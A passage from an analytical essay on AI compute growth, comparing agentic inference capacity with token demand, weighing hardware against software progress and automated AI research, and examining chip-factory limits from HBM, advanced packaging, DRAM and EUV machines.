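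In another test, Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, and the GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicts, according to iXBT. The index rates what the hardware could do and does not account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. Immature software also held back Nvidia's racks in the coding-agent test by Quilici and colleagues.

If every chip falls short of its rating by the same factor, the 4.6-fold growth does not change. In the worst case, Blackwell chips reach half their rating while all older chips reach theirs in full. Blackwell's contribution to the 4.6 would then fall from about 3.4 to 1.7, and total growth would still be at least 2.9-fold. So agentic capacity probably grew faster than 8-bit capacity, though perhaps by much less than the index indicates. Better software could later make up the shortfall in chip performance without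 new chips.

Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow, partly for the same reason that growth in the stock of computing capacity is slowing. According to iXBT, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, well below the 4.6-fold growth in the stock of agentic capacity. If a full year's additions also grow 3.3-fold, that stock will grow about 3.6-fold in the year to mid-2027.

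Hardware improvements will probably be smaller too. The move from the H200 to the GB300 brought a domain nine times as large, 4-bit arithmetic and twice the memory. In Epoch AI's model, the next step, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, brings a gain of only about 2.2 times per chip. The domain stays at 72 chips, so there is no further saving from spreading the weights over more chips.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

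In May, Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, the rate it then estimated for computing capacity, with little difference between short and long contexts. In the newer figures, growth differs by type of work. Capacity for work limited by arithmetic, such as reading new prompts, has probably been growing more slowly than 3.4-fold a year, since 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If the index is right, capacity for cached agent work has been growing faster than 3.4-fold.

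Demand seems to be growing much faster. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had grown about 10-fold in a year.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use if they worked like today's heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers said they used AI every day. If that share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they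 would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell racks could supply 6 billion. With prompts of 128,000 tokens that are not cached, they could supply only 500 million, which would not be enough for the upper estimate. When demand overtakes supply depends on the gap between them and on both growth rates:

years until demand reaches supply = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(growth of demand ÷ growth of supply)

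At 25 input tokens per output token, Exponential View's 5 billion tokens per second include only about 190 million output tokens. Supply at that length is about 30 times larger. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years. If demand is already at the 4 billion per second of the Apple example, it would catch up in less than five months. If agentic capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year instead, catching up would take more than four years in the first case and about six months in the second.

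The starting point is so uncertain because nobody knows which models produce the tokens. A token in a short search summary from a small model counts the same as one in a long answer from a trillion-weight model. The figures for software engineers are also weak, because Apple's $300 is a reported spending limit rather than average use. It buys only 5 million output tokens a day from Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 4.7. Estimates of the number of software engineers range from 20 million to 50 million.

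Part of the 10-fold growth is a response to lower prices, since GPT-4o cost 4 to 6 times less than GPT-4 did at launch. The 10-fold figure therefore does not show how fast demand would grow at a constant price.

Agents make token counts an even poorer guide to the computing required. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, while people's grew 2.8-fold. But more than 85% of the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens were cached text that the models had already processed. At most 1.1 trillion were new, fewer than the 1.4 trillion tokens from people. Since cached tokens need almost no prefill arithmetic, this growth increases demand for memory much more than demand for FLOP/s. OpenRouter is only one platform, and it infers from usage patterns whether a customer is a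 person or an agent.

Revenue is a measure of demand that doesn't require counting tokens. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that AI revenue has grown faster than investment, which rose 118% at five large technology companies in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Customers are evidently willing to pay for much of the new capacity. But revenue depends on prices, so its growth doesn't show that demand for tokens would grow 10-fold at a fixed price.

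There are also signs that computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, and everyday users to move to smaller models that soon become as capable.

That shift may already explain much of the apparent gap. Google's and Exponential View's figures show 10-fold growth in tokens served, and providers cannot serve more tokens than their chips can produce. If hardware capacity grew only three- to fivefold, either many chips had been idle or the average token came to need less computing, because of smaller models, better software or more caching. The figures are good evidence that use is growing very fast, but weaker evidence that demand for tokens from a model of fixed size is growing 10-fold a year.

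## Whether the growth needs new technology

There is a simple argument that AI can keep growing rapidly with few technical improvements. Factories can multiply the world's memory, interconnection and computing power by making more of the chips they already make, and more of the same hardware produces more capable AI.

Several researchers hold views close to parts of this argument. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim attribute the growth of the largest AI systems mainly to a surge in investment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from using more compute. Neither group claims that AI could do without any improvements.

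The argument is much stronger if "improvement" means only inventions, such as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and not routine engineering, such as a new chip generation every two years.

### More chips or better chips

Pilz and his co-authors fitted trends to 57 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and were then among the world's ten most powerful. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which together give the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance. The leading systems at the start and end of the period, Summit at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and xAI's Colossus, show nearly the same split between more chips and faster chips.

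| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Increase | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57× | 2.5× |
| Chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 7× | 1.6× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× | 1.9× |

Half of the growth came from using more chips and half from higher performance per chip. But newer chips also cost more and use more power, so this split exaggerates the contribution of better technology. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, a rate similar to that of performance per watt. Measured in dollars, about 70% of the growth came from higher spending and 30% from better hardware.

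Fifty-seven copies of Summit would match the rated performance of Colossus. They would contain 1.6 million chips of a type introduced in 2017. They would draw about 740 megawatts (2.5 times as much as Colossus) and cost about $11 billion (1.6 times as much). Getting that many slow chips to work on a single training run would also be far harder. The researchers think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time.

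Comparing companies with governments also suggests that money mattered more than technology. Both could buy much the same chips, yet the leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year at companies and 1.9-fold in the public sector. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the researchers consider the shift towards companies one of its more reliable findings.

More recent figures also suggest that most of the growth comes from using more power and more chips, not from better technology. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power grew about 4-fold a year. More power therefore accounts for about 80% of the growth and better efficiency for the rest. When Broadcom's quarterly shipments of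 TPU computing capacity doubled in 2026, the larger number of chips accounted for about 70% of the increase. In the year to the third quarter of 2024, nearly all the growth in Nvidia's and Google's shipments came from shipping more chips, because the average chip barely improved.

Training compute has also grown because companies let training runs go on for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the length of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. The best performance of company systems, counting their use of lower-precision numbers, grew 3-fold a year, and together these give the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute. Longer runs need no new hardware, but this source of growth will run out soon. At the same rate, the largest runs would take 16 months by 2030, which is probably too long to be worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better chips and software.

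### Building the 2025 stock from 2020 chips

Comparing Nvidia's H100 with its A100, the best AI chip of 2020, gives a sense of how much harder the boom would have been if chips had stopped improving that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 215,200 A100s count as 67,855 H100-equivalents, so one H100 does the work of about 3.2 A100s. The same data list the A100 at a rated power of 400 watts and a price of $12,000, and the H100 at 700 watts and $25,000.

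| To supply 15 million H100-equivalents | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 million | 15 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 19 GW | 10.5 GW |
| Power of the whole data centres | about 38 GW | about 21 GW |
| Price of the chips | $570 billion | $375 billion |
| HBM, at 80 GB per chip | 3.8 exabytes | 1.2 exabytes |

The third row follows Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The actual mix of chips has a rated power of just over 10 gigawatts, close to the figure for H100s. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents, every number in the table would be a third higher.

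Using the older chips would have cost about 50% more and taken 80% more power. The extra 17 gigawatts is more than three times what New York City uses on average. Using them would also have tripled the HBM, which would leave more room for users' KV caches, but factories would have had to make all that extra memory.

If chips stopped improving, a company would have to increase both its spending and its power use 2.5-fold a year to keep performance growing 2.5-fold a year. At present, spending grows 1.9-fold a year and power use 2.0-fold. The difference would compound, so after five years the largest system would cost four times as much as on the present trend and use three times as much power. If spending instead kept growing 1.9-fold a year, performance would also grow 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months instead of every nine.

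Building more of the same hardware can sustain fast growth for as long as someone can pay for it and power it. Better chips make the growth noticeably faster and cheaper, and they matter more for agentic inference than these figures indicate, judging by the GB300's eightfold lead over the H200 on the Inference Performance Index.

### How much of the progress comes from software

More of the same hardware would be enough if a model's ability depended only on how much computation went into it. It also depends on software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms. Researchers usually measure software progress by how many times less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability. They multiply it by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective compute":

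growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × software progress

software's share = ln(software progress) ÷ ln(growth in effective compute)

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's leading model of 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calculates from this and similar models that software improved 2- to 5-fold a year.

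Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold. Eli, in the LessWrong forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates 6.3-fold. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will be able to restrain advanced AI, gives the range in the literature as 3- to 60-fold.

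The table shows what these rates imply if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the figure Eli uses.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9× | 32% |
| 3× | 14× | 42% |
| 6.3× | 28× | 55% |
| 10× | 45× | 60% |
| 60× | 270× | 73% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, software accounts for about a third of the progress. Without software improvements, additional chips would have to make up that third to keep AI improving at its present speed.

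### Why the estimates are so far apart

One common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. There are usually only a few such models, so the slope can be implausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if one model needs a fifth as much compute as another released a month earlier, careless use of the method could show a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 240 million-fold. In a related check, the paper measured how fast ability rose at a fixed amount of training compute and found rates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale.

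MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the line-fitting method with a separate slope for each level of ability. The 60-fold figure is an average of those slopes, weighted by the author's judgement of how much each should count. It measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. Catching up in this way is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, though someone had to train BERT first. The rate of catching up is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

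The other method is to fit a statistical model that predicts AI systems' ability from compute and time. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024, assuming that all developers had equally good software at any given date, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

Both methods largely leave out what happens after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, because companies publish too little about how much compute it uses. This could be a big omission. According to an August 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. But benchmarks can also overstate progress, because developers can tune models to do well on tests in ways that don't carry over to real work.

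I would put more weight on the range from 2- to 10-fold than on any single estimate within it.

### A few inventions or many

The argument might still hold in its narrower form even if software supplied half of the progress, as long as that half came from very few inventions. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence that it did.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. To find out where this gain came from, researchers later trained small models and changed one component at a time. Most changes improved efficiency less than 2-fold. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of language model that processes text one token at a time. When the researchers combined the changes in one model, they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement.

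They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew as developers used more compute, even in years without new inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute levels of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM:

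- Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a factor of 352.
- Switching to the "Chinchilla" rule, from an earlier rule that used too little text for the size of the model, gave 3.7.
- Everything else they counted gave about 2.6.

The gain depends heavily on the starting point. Measured against an early Transformer instead of an LSTM, it is only 3,360 ÷ 352 ≈ 9.5-fold, or about 1.45-fold a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can lead people to mistake the growing advantage of one algorithm for a series of new ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. It found no gain in training from multi-query attention, a later change that makes the KV cache smaller.

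This is good evidence that one big invention and a lot of computation explain much of the progress up to 2023, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. As Ho points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusion is about models trained with 10²³, a million times more. The experiments also left out better data and post-training.

Those omissions matter most for recent progress. Ho observes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. An algorithm that works better at larger scale cannot explain these gains. Better data is a more likely cause. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text written by other models, and they spend heavily on data. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than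 $1 billion.

Improving data takes money and labour more than invention, which fits the claim that few inventions are needed. But it requires something other than more of the same hardware, so a company that bought only chips would have missed these gains.

### More output from the same chips

Better software also lets existing chips produce more tokens. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that the output of a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-R1 rose 2.7-fold in six months, with no change in hardware. Engineers sped up the basic operations, separated prefill from decode, spread the experts over more chips and used multi-token prediction. The gain on Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, was 1.5-fold.

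Both figures come from Nvidia. The first is probably high mainly because the software was unfinished when the racks were new, so that rate probably won't continue. If it did, output would rise more than 7-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* looked at a longer period and found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for the best models. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and part from cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year for better algorithms. The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved much more slowly, by roughly 1.3-fold a year. Software has therefore saved more than hardware for someone running a model of fixed ability.

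### When AI supplies the improvements

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a future in which AI systems, rather than people, make the needed improvements. It describes three feedback loops, in which AI systems write better AI software, design better chips, and help to build and run the factories that make chips. The software loop could be the fastest because new code can run on existing chips. A new chip design has to be manufactured first, and a new factory takes years to build.

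Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the software loop. The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that recent progress came half from compute and half from software, a split near the middle of the table above. Forethought says the results depend heavily on guesswork.

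The main unknown is how much progress each increase in research effort buys. Call this r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the amount of research they do each month. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

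If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first took three months, then under the formula an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about ten months, so some limit outside the formula would have to stop the process. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

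Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's point that these estimates assume software improves only 3-fold a year. If the true rate is higher, past research effort produced more progress than the estimates assume, and r is higher too.

The findings on the Transformer are evidence that few inventions were needed in the past, but they are also evidence against a rapid software loop. If most software gains appear only when developers train with more compute, automated researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of such gains. Ho thinks the net effect is unclear, partly because these researchers might find ways around the shortage of compute.

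Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI already speeds up the work of AI companies. Lee and Kwa examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for Epoch AI. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that programmers are producing more, but it doesn't show that research has sped up by the same factor. Writing code is only one step in an experiment, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run it.

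In July 2026 Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch AI, raised a different objection. Even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up a problem, coordinate and combine the results, and models of the software loop leave out how well they could do this. The effect could be large. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, adding researchers can't make it go more than ten times as fast, although making each researcher think faster would still help.

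Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments would improve it most. One useful experiment would give research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Until someone does this at a realistic scale, I don't think the existing estimates of r can settle whether AI-driven research would speed up or fade out.

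## Limits from chip factories and their equipment

If AI can keep growing by using more of the same chips, its growth will still depend on chip factories, which take longer to build than data centres. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Amazon has built some data centres in as little as eight months, while a new chip factory takes two to three years. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that by 2030 chip production will limit AI computing more than electricity will.

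### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same chip. They build up the circuits in layers. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, a step called lithography, and other machines then add or remove material according to the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines in volume. A wafer for the "3-nanometre" process, which many of the newest AI chips use, goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV.

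TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, which hold the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control about 90% of the DRAM market, according to InfoCom's *Συνεχίζεται η έλλειψη μνήμης DRAM λόγω της ζήτησης AI* (2026). These companies also stack DRAM chips into HBM. TSMC then mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. It makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and starts packaging about eight weeks before shipping.

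The table compares these steps. Epoch AI estimated the figures for logic, HBM and packaging, and the shares it gives cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The figures for EUV machines come from ASML (2026), and those for DRAM come from TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025).

| Step | Yearly capacity | AI's share | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
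| EUV machines | about 65 machines (2026) | no estimate | 30% more planned for 2027 |
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers (2025) | about 12% | 2–3 years for a new factory |
| DRAM wafers | 40 exabytes (2026) | nearly 20% | about 2 years for a new factory |
| HBM | $31.6 billion (2025) | over 90% | depends on DRAM factories |
| Advanced packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers (2025) | over 90% | capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |

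### Why packaging and HBM ran short first

An AI chip needs a processor, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of them limits how many chips companies can make. To double their output in 2025, the four designers would have needed about 24% of the world's advanced logic wafers. They could have bought the extra wafers by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips. Doubling their packaging and HBM would have taken more than 180% of the world's supply, and outbidding other customers would have gained them only a little more.

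All three HBM makers had practically sold out, which is better evidence of a shortage than a high share. A product with only one use always goes to that use, so a high share doesn't prove that the product is scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that customers even offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded from roughly 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%. By then HBM was scarcer than packaging, because new chips such as Nvidia's B300 carried twice as much as the H200. American export controls had closed off sales to China, where Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024. That gave American designers a one-time increase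 in supply.

### Leading-edge logic in 2026

The supply of advanced logic chips has since become tight as well. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved major AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI takes just under 60% of this process's output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

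These shares are not comparable with the 12% for 2025, which also covers the older 4- and 5-nanometre processes, so it is fairer to compare numbers of wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives capacity as 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, or about 2 million a year. AI's share would then be about 1.2 million wafers, three times the total of about 400,000 advanced wafers of all kinds for the four designers in 2025. However, the 2026 figure may include AI-related chips other than accelerators.

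TSMC could not meet demand. TechNode reported in June that prices would probably rise by about 15%. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that both chip processes and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply in September.

AI companies can still take some wafers from phone makers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But once AI takes 86% of the output, most further growth has to come from new production lines. *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향* (김, 2026) cites forecasts in Taiwanese newspapers that TSMC's combined 3- and 2-nanometre capacity will rise from about 250,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to more than 400,000 in 2028, or about 26% a year. The forecasts rely on unnamed sources and depend on new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan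 opening on time.

### Memory prices and SK Hynix's forecast

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now by far the most expensive part of an AI chip. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of the total rose from 52% to 63%, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15% and logic's stayed at 13–14%. Epoch AI finds that HBM's 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in its cost estimates all shifted the share in the same direction.

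Ordinary DRAM has become expensive too, because HBM competes with it for wafers. Counterpoint Research found that memory prices more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Patel estimates that phone memory, which used to cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte, cost about $12 by March, adding about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone.

SK Hynix, which makes more than half of the world's HBM, says the shortage could last through 2030. The company profits from the shortage. Its latest quarterly operating profit was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80% (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The forecast also helps the company, because customers who expect years of shortage are more willing to sign long contracts and investors will pay more for the shares. The chief executive made an earlier forecast, that 2027 would be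 the worst year of the shortage, on the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

The company's contracts are better evidence than its forecasts. Customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, but Ganglani mentions none for later years. The company's shares have fallen by more than half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors fear that AI spending will slow.

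Most independent forecasters expect a shorter shortage. Counterpoint's analysts expect supply and demand to balance in 2028, according to InfoCom. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reported in February that the gap between HBM supply and demand was already narrowing because of delayed chip upgrades and growing inventories. But Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect manufacturers to meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027.

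Maruccia also reports that output would have to grow about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while Counterpoint expects 7.5%. This cannot be the same gap as the 60% figure, because raising output from 60% to 100% of demand takes a 67% increase even if demand stays the same, and two years of 12% growth add only 25%. The 12% may refer to DRAM as a whole. A shortage through 2027 therefore seems likely, but there is much less evidence for one lasting until 2030.

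### When would AI need all the DRAM?

Suppose AI takes 20% of DRAM wafer capacity in 2026, its use doubles every year and total capacity grows 12% a year. Then:

years until AI needs all the capacity = ln(1 ÷ 0.20) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.12) ≈ 2.8

The table shows the same calculation year by year, with total capacity in 2026 set to 100.

| Year | Total capacity | AI's use | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
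| 2026 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2027 | 112 | 40 | 72 |
| 2028 | 125 | 80 | 45 |
| 2029 | 140 | 160 | nothing |

TrendForce cites the 20% figure from Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. The figure rests on a doubtful comparison, because the newspaper seems to have compared the memory that AI services need at any one time with a full year's DRAM production.

However, an estimate based on chip shipments is similar. AI chips held nearly 2 exabytes of HBM at the end of 2025. If two-thirds of that was added in 2025, as with computing capacity, that year's chips used about 1.3 exabytes. Doubling this gives 2.6 exabytes for 2026. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so AI's share would be about 20% to 26%.

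The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The growth rates in it are illustrations, except for Counterpoint's 7.5%.

| Change | Years until AI reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Other users keep half of what they use now | 2.1 |
| Total capacity grows only 7.5% a year | 2.6 |
| New factories raise growth to 25% a year from 2028 | 3.2 |
| Each wafer holds 10% more bytes every year | 3.3 |
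| New factories and more bytes per wafer together | 4.0 |
| AI's use grows 50% a year instead of doubling | 5.5 |

**Displaced consumer demand.** The original calculation already assumes that AI can take every wafer from phones, PCs and ordinary servers. If those users kept everything they have now, AI would run short in 2027, needing 40 units but getting only 32. The price increases allow AI's use to keep doubling by pushing other buyers out. In March, Patel projected that phone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. But most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones with little memory, so halving sales would free less than half of the phone industry's DRAM.

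Memory makers regularly improve their processes to fit more bytes on each wafer, and they hope to introduce "3D DRAM", which stacks memory cells vertically within a chip, around the end of the decade. Patel thinks 3D DRAM is likely to succeed eventually, but manufacturers would have to refit their factories extensively. HBM4, however, needs more wafer capacity per gigabyte than earlier HBM.

AI companies could save far more wafers by using standard DRAM instead of HBM, but it is too slow for most of their work. Patel calculates that one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second. Standard DRAM using the same length of the processor's edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less. Decode would slow accordingly. Patel doubts that many customers would accept slower models, even at much lower prices.

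**New factories.** According to InfoCom, SK Hynix aims to complete a factory in Yongin in February 2027, and Micron plans to begin making HBM in the United States and Singapore that year. Micron's new factory in Hiroshima and full production at Samsung's HBM factory in Pyeongtaek are not due before 2028. Even 25% annual growth in production from then on would delay the limit by only about five months, because AI's use is doubling.

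The date of the limit depends most on how fast AI's own demand grows. Micron estimates that the HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but those figures reflect price changes as well as volume. If wafer use grows only 50% a year, the limit would be reached in 2032 instead of 2029.

### Machines and wafers per gigawatt

EUV machines could become the tightest limit later in the decade, because both logic and memory production require them. Patel estimates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers require 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million EUV exposures.

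exposures per machine per year = 75 per hour × 8,760 hours × 90% ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt per year = 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. The machines would cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion.

He estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use and expected ASML to increase its output from about 70 a year to slightly over 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to produce 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if all of them were used only for AI.

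ASML has since announced a faster expansion. In July 2026, it planned to raise its annual capacity for standard EUV machines by 30%, from about 65 in 2026 to about 85 in 2027, and was considering another 30% increase, to about 110, in 2028. Patel had not expected that level until about 2030. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 17 EUV sales in the third quarter, which is consistent with about 65 a year.

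The table compares ASML's plans with the growth of AI. It assumes 275 ASML machines at the start of 2026 and output of 110 machines a year after 2028. The AI chips added in 2025 need roughly 13 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about two-thirds of the total for all AI chips in existence by then. The amount of computing capacity added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and computing per watt improves about 1.25-fold a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips doubles.

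| Year | New AI chips on this trend | EUV machines at year's end | Most AI chips they could make in a year | Share AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 GW | 340 | 97 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 52 GW | 425 | 121 GW | 43% |
| 2028 | 104 GW | 535 | 153 GW | 68% |
| 2029 | 208 GW | 645 | 184 GW | 113% |

AI would need every EUV machine in the world by 2029, the same year it would need all the DRAM. Both calculations assume that AI's needs double every year, so the matching dates don't strongly confirm each other.

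Logic wafers could run out slightly earlier. TSMC is expected to produce 400,000 wafers a month in 2028, or 4.8 million a year. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 87 gigawatts, while continuing the trend would require 104 gigawatts. This estimate excludes TSMC's older processes and its competitors, but it assumes that phone and PC makers get no 3- or 2-nanometre wafers.

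Patel deliberately left improvements in the machines out of the calculation. ASML has made its machines considerably faster over the years and sells upgrades for older ones. If every machine became twice as fast, the limit would be reached about a year later.

Factories could also make AI chips on older processes without EUV. Chinese companies already make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times with older lithography machines. Patel thinks others may do the same if computing becomes valuable enough, but not on a large scale. Nvidia's A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, so the earlier comparison with the H100 gives an idea of the extra cost and power. A chip designed today for the same process would do better, but models would still have to run across more chips and lose time sending data between them.

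### High prices and new capacity

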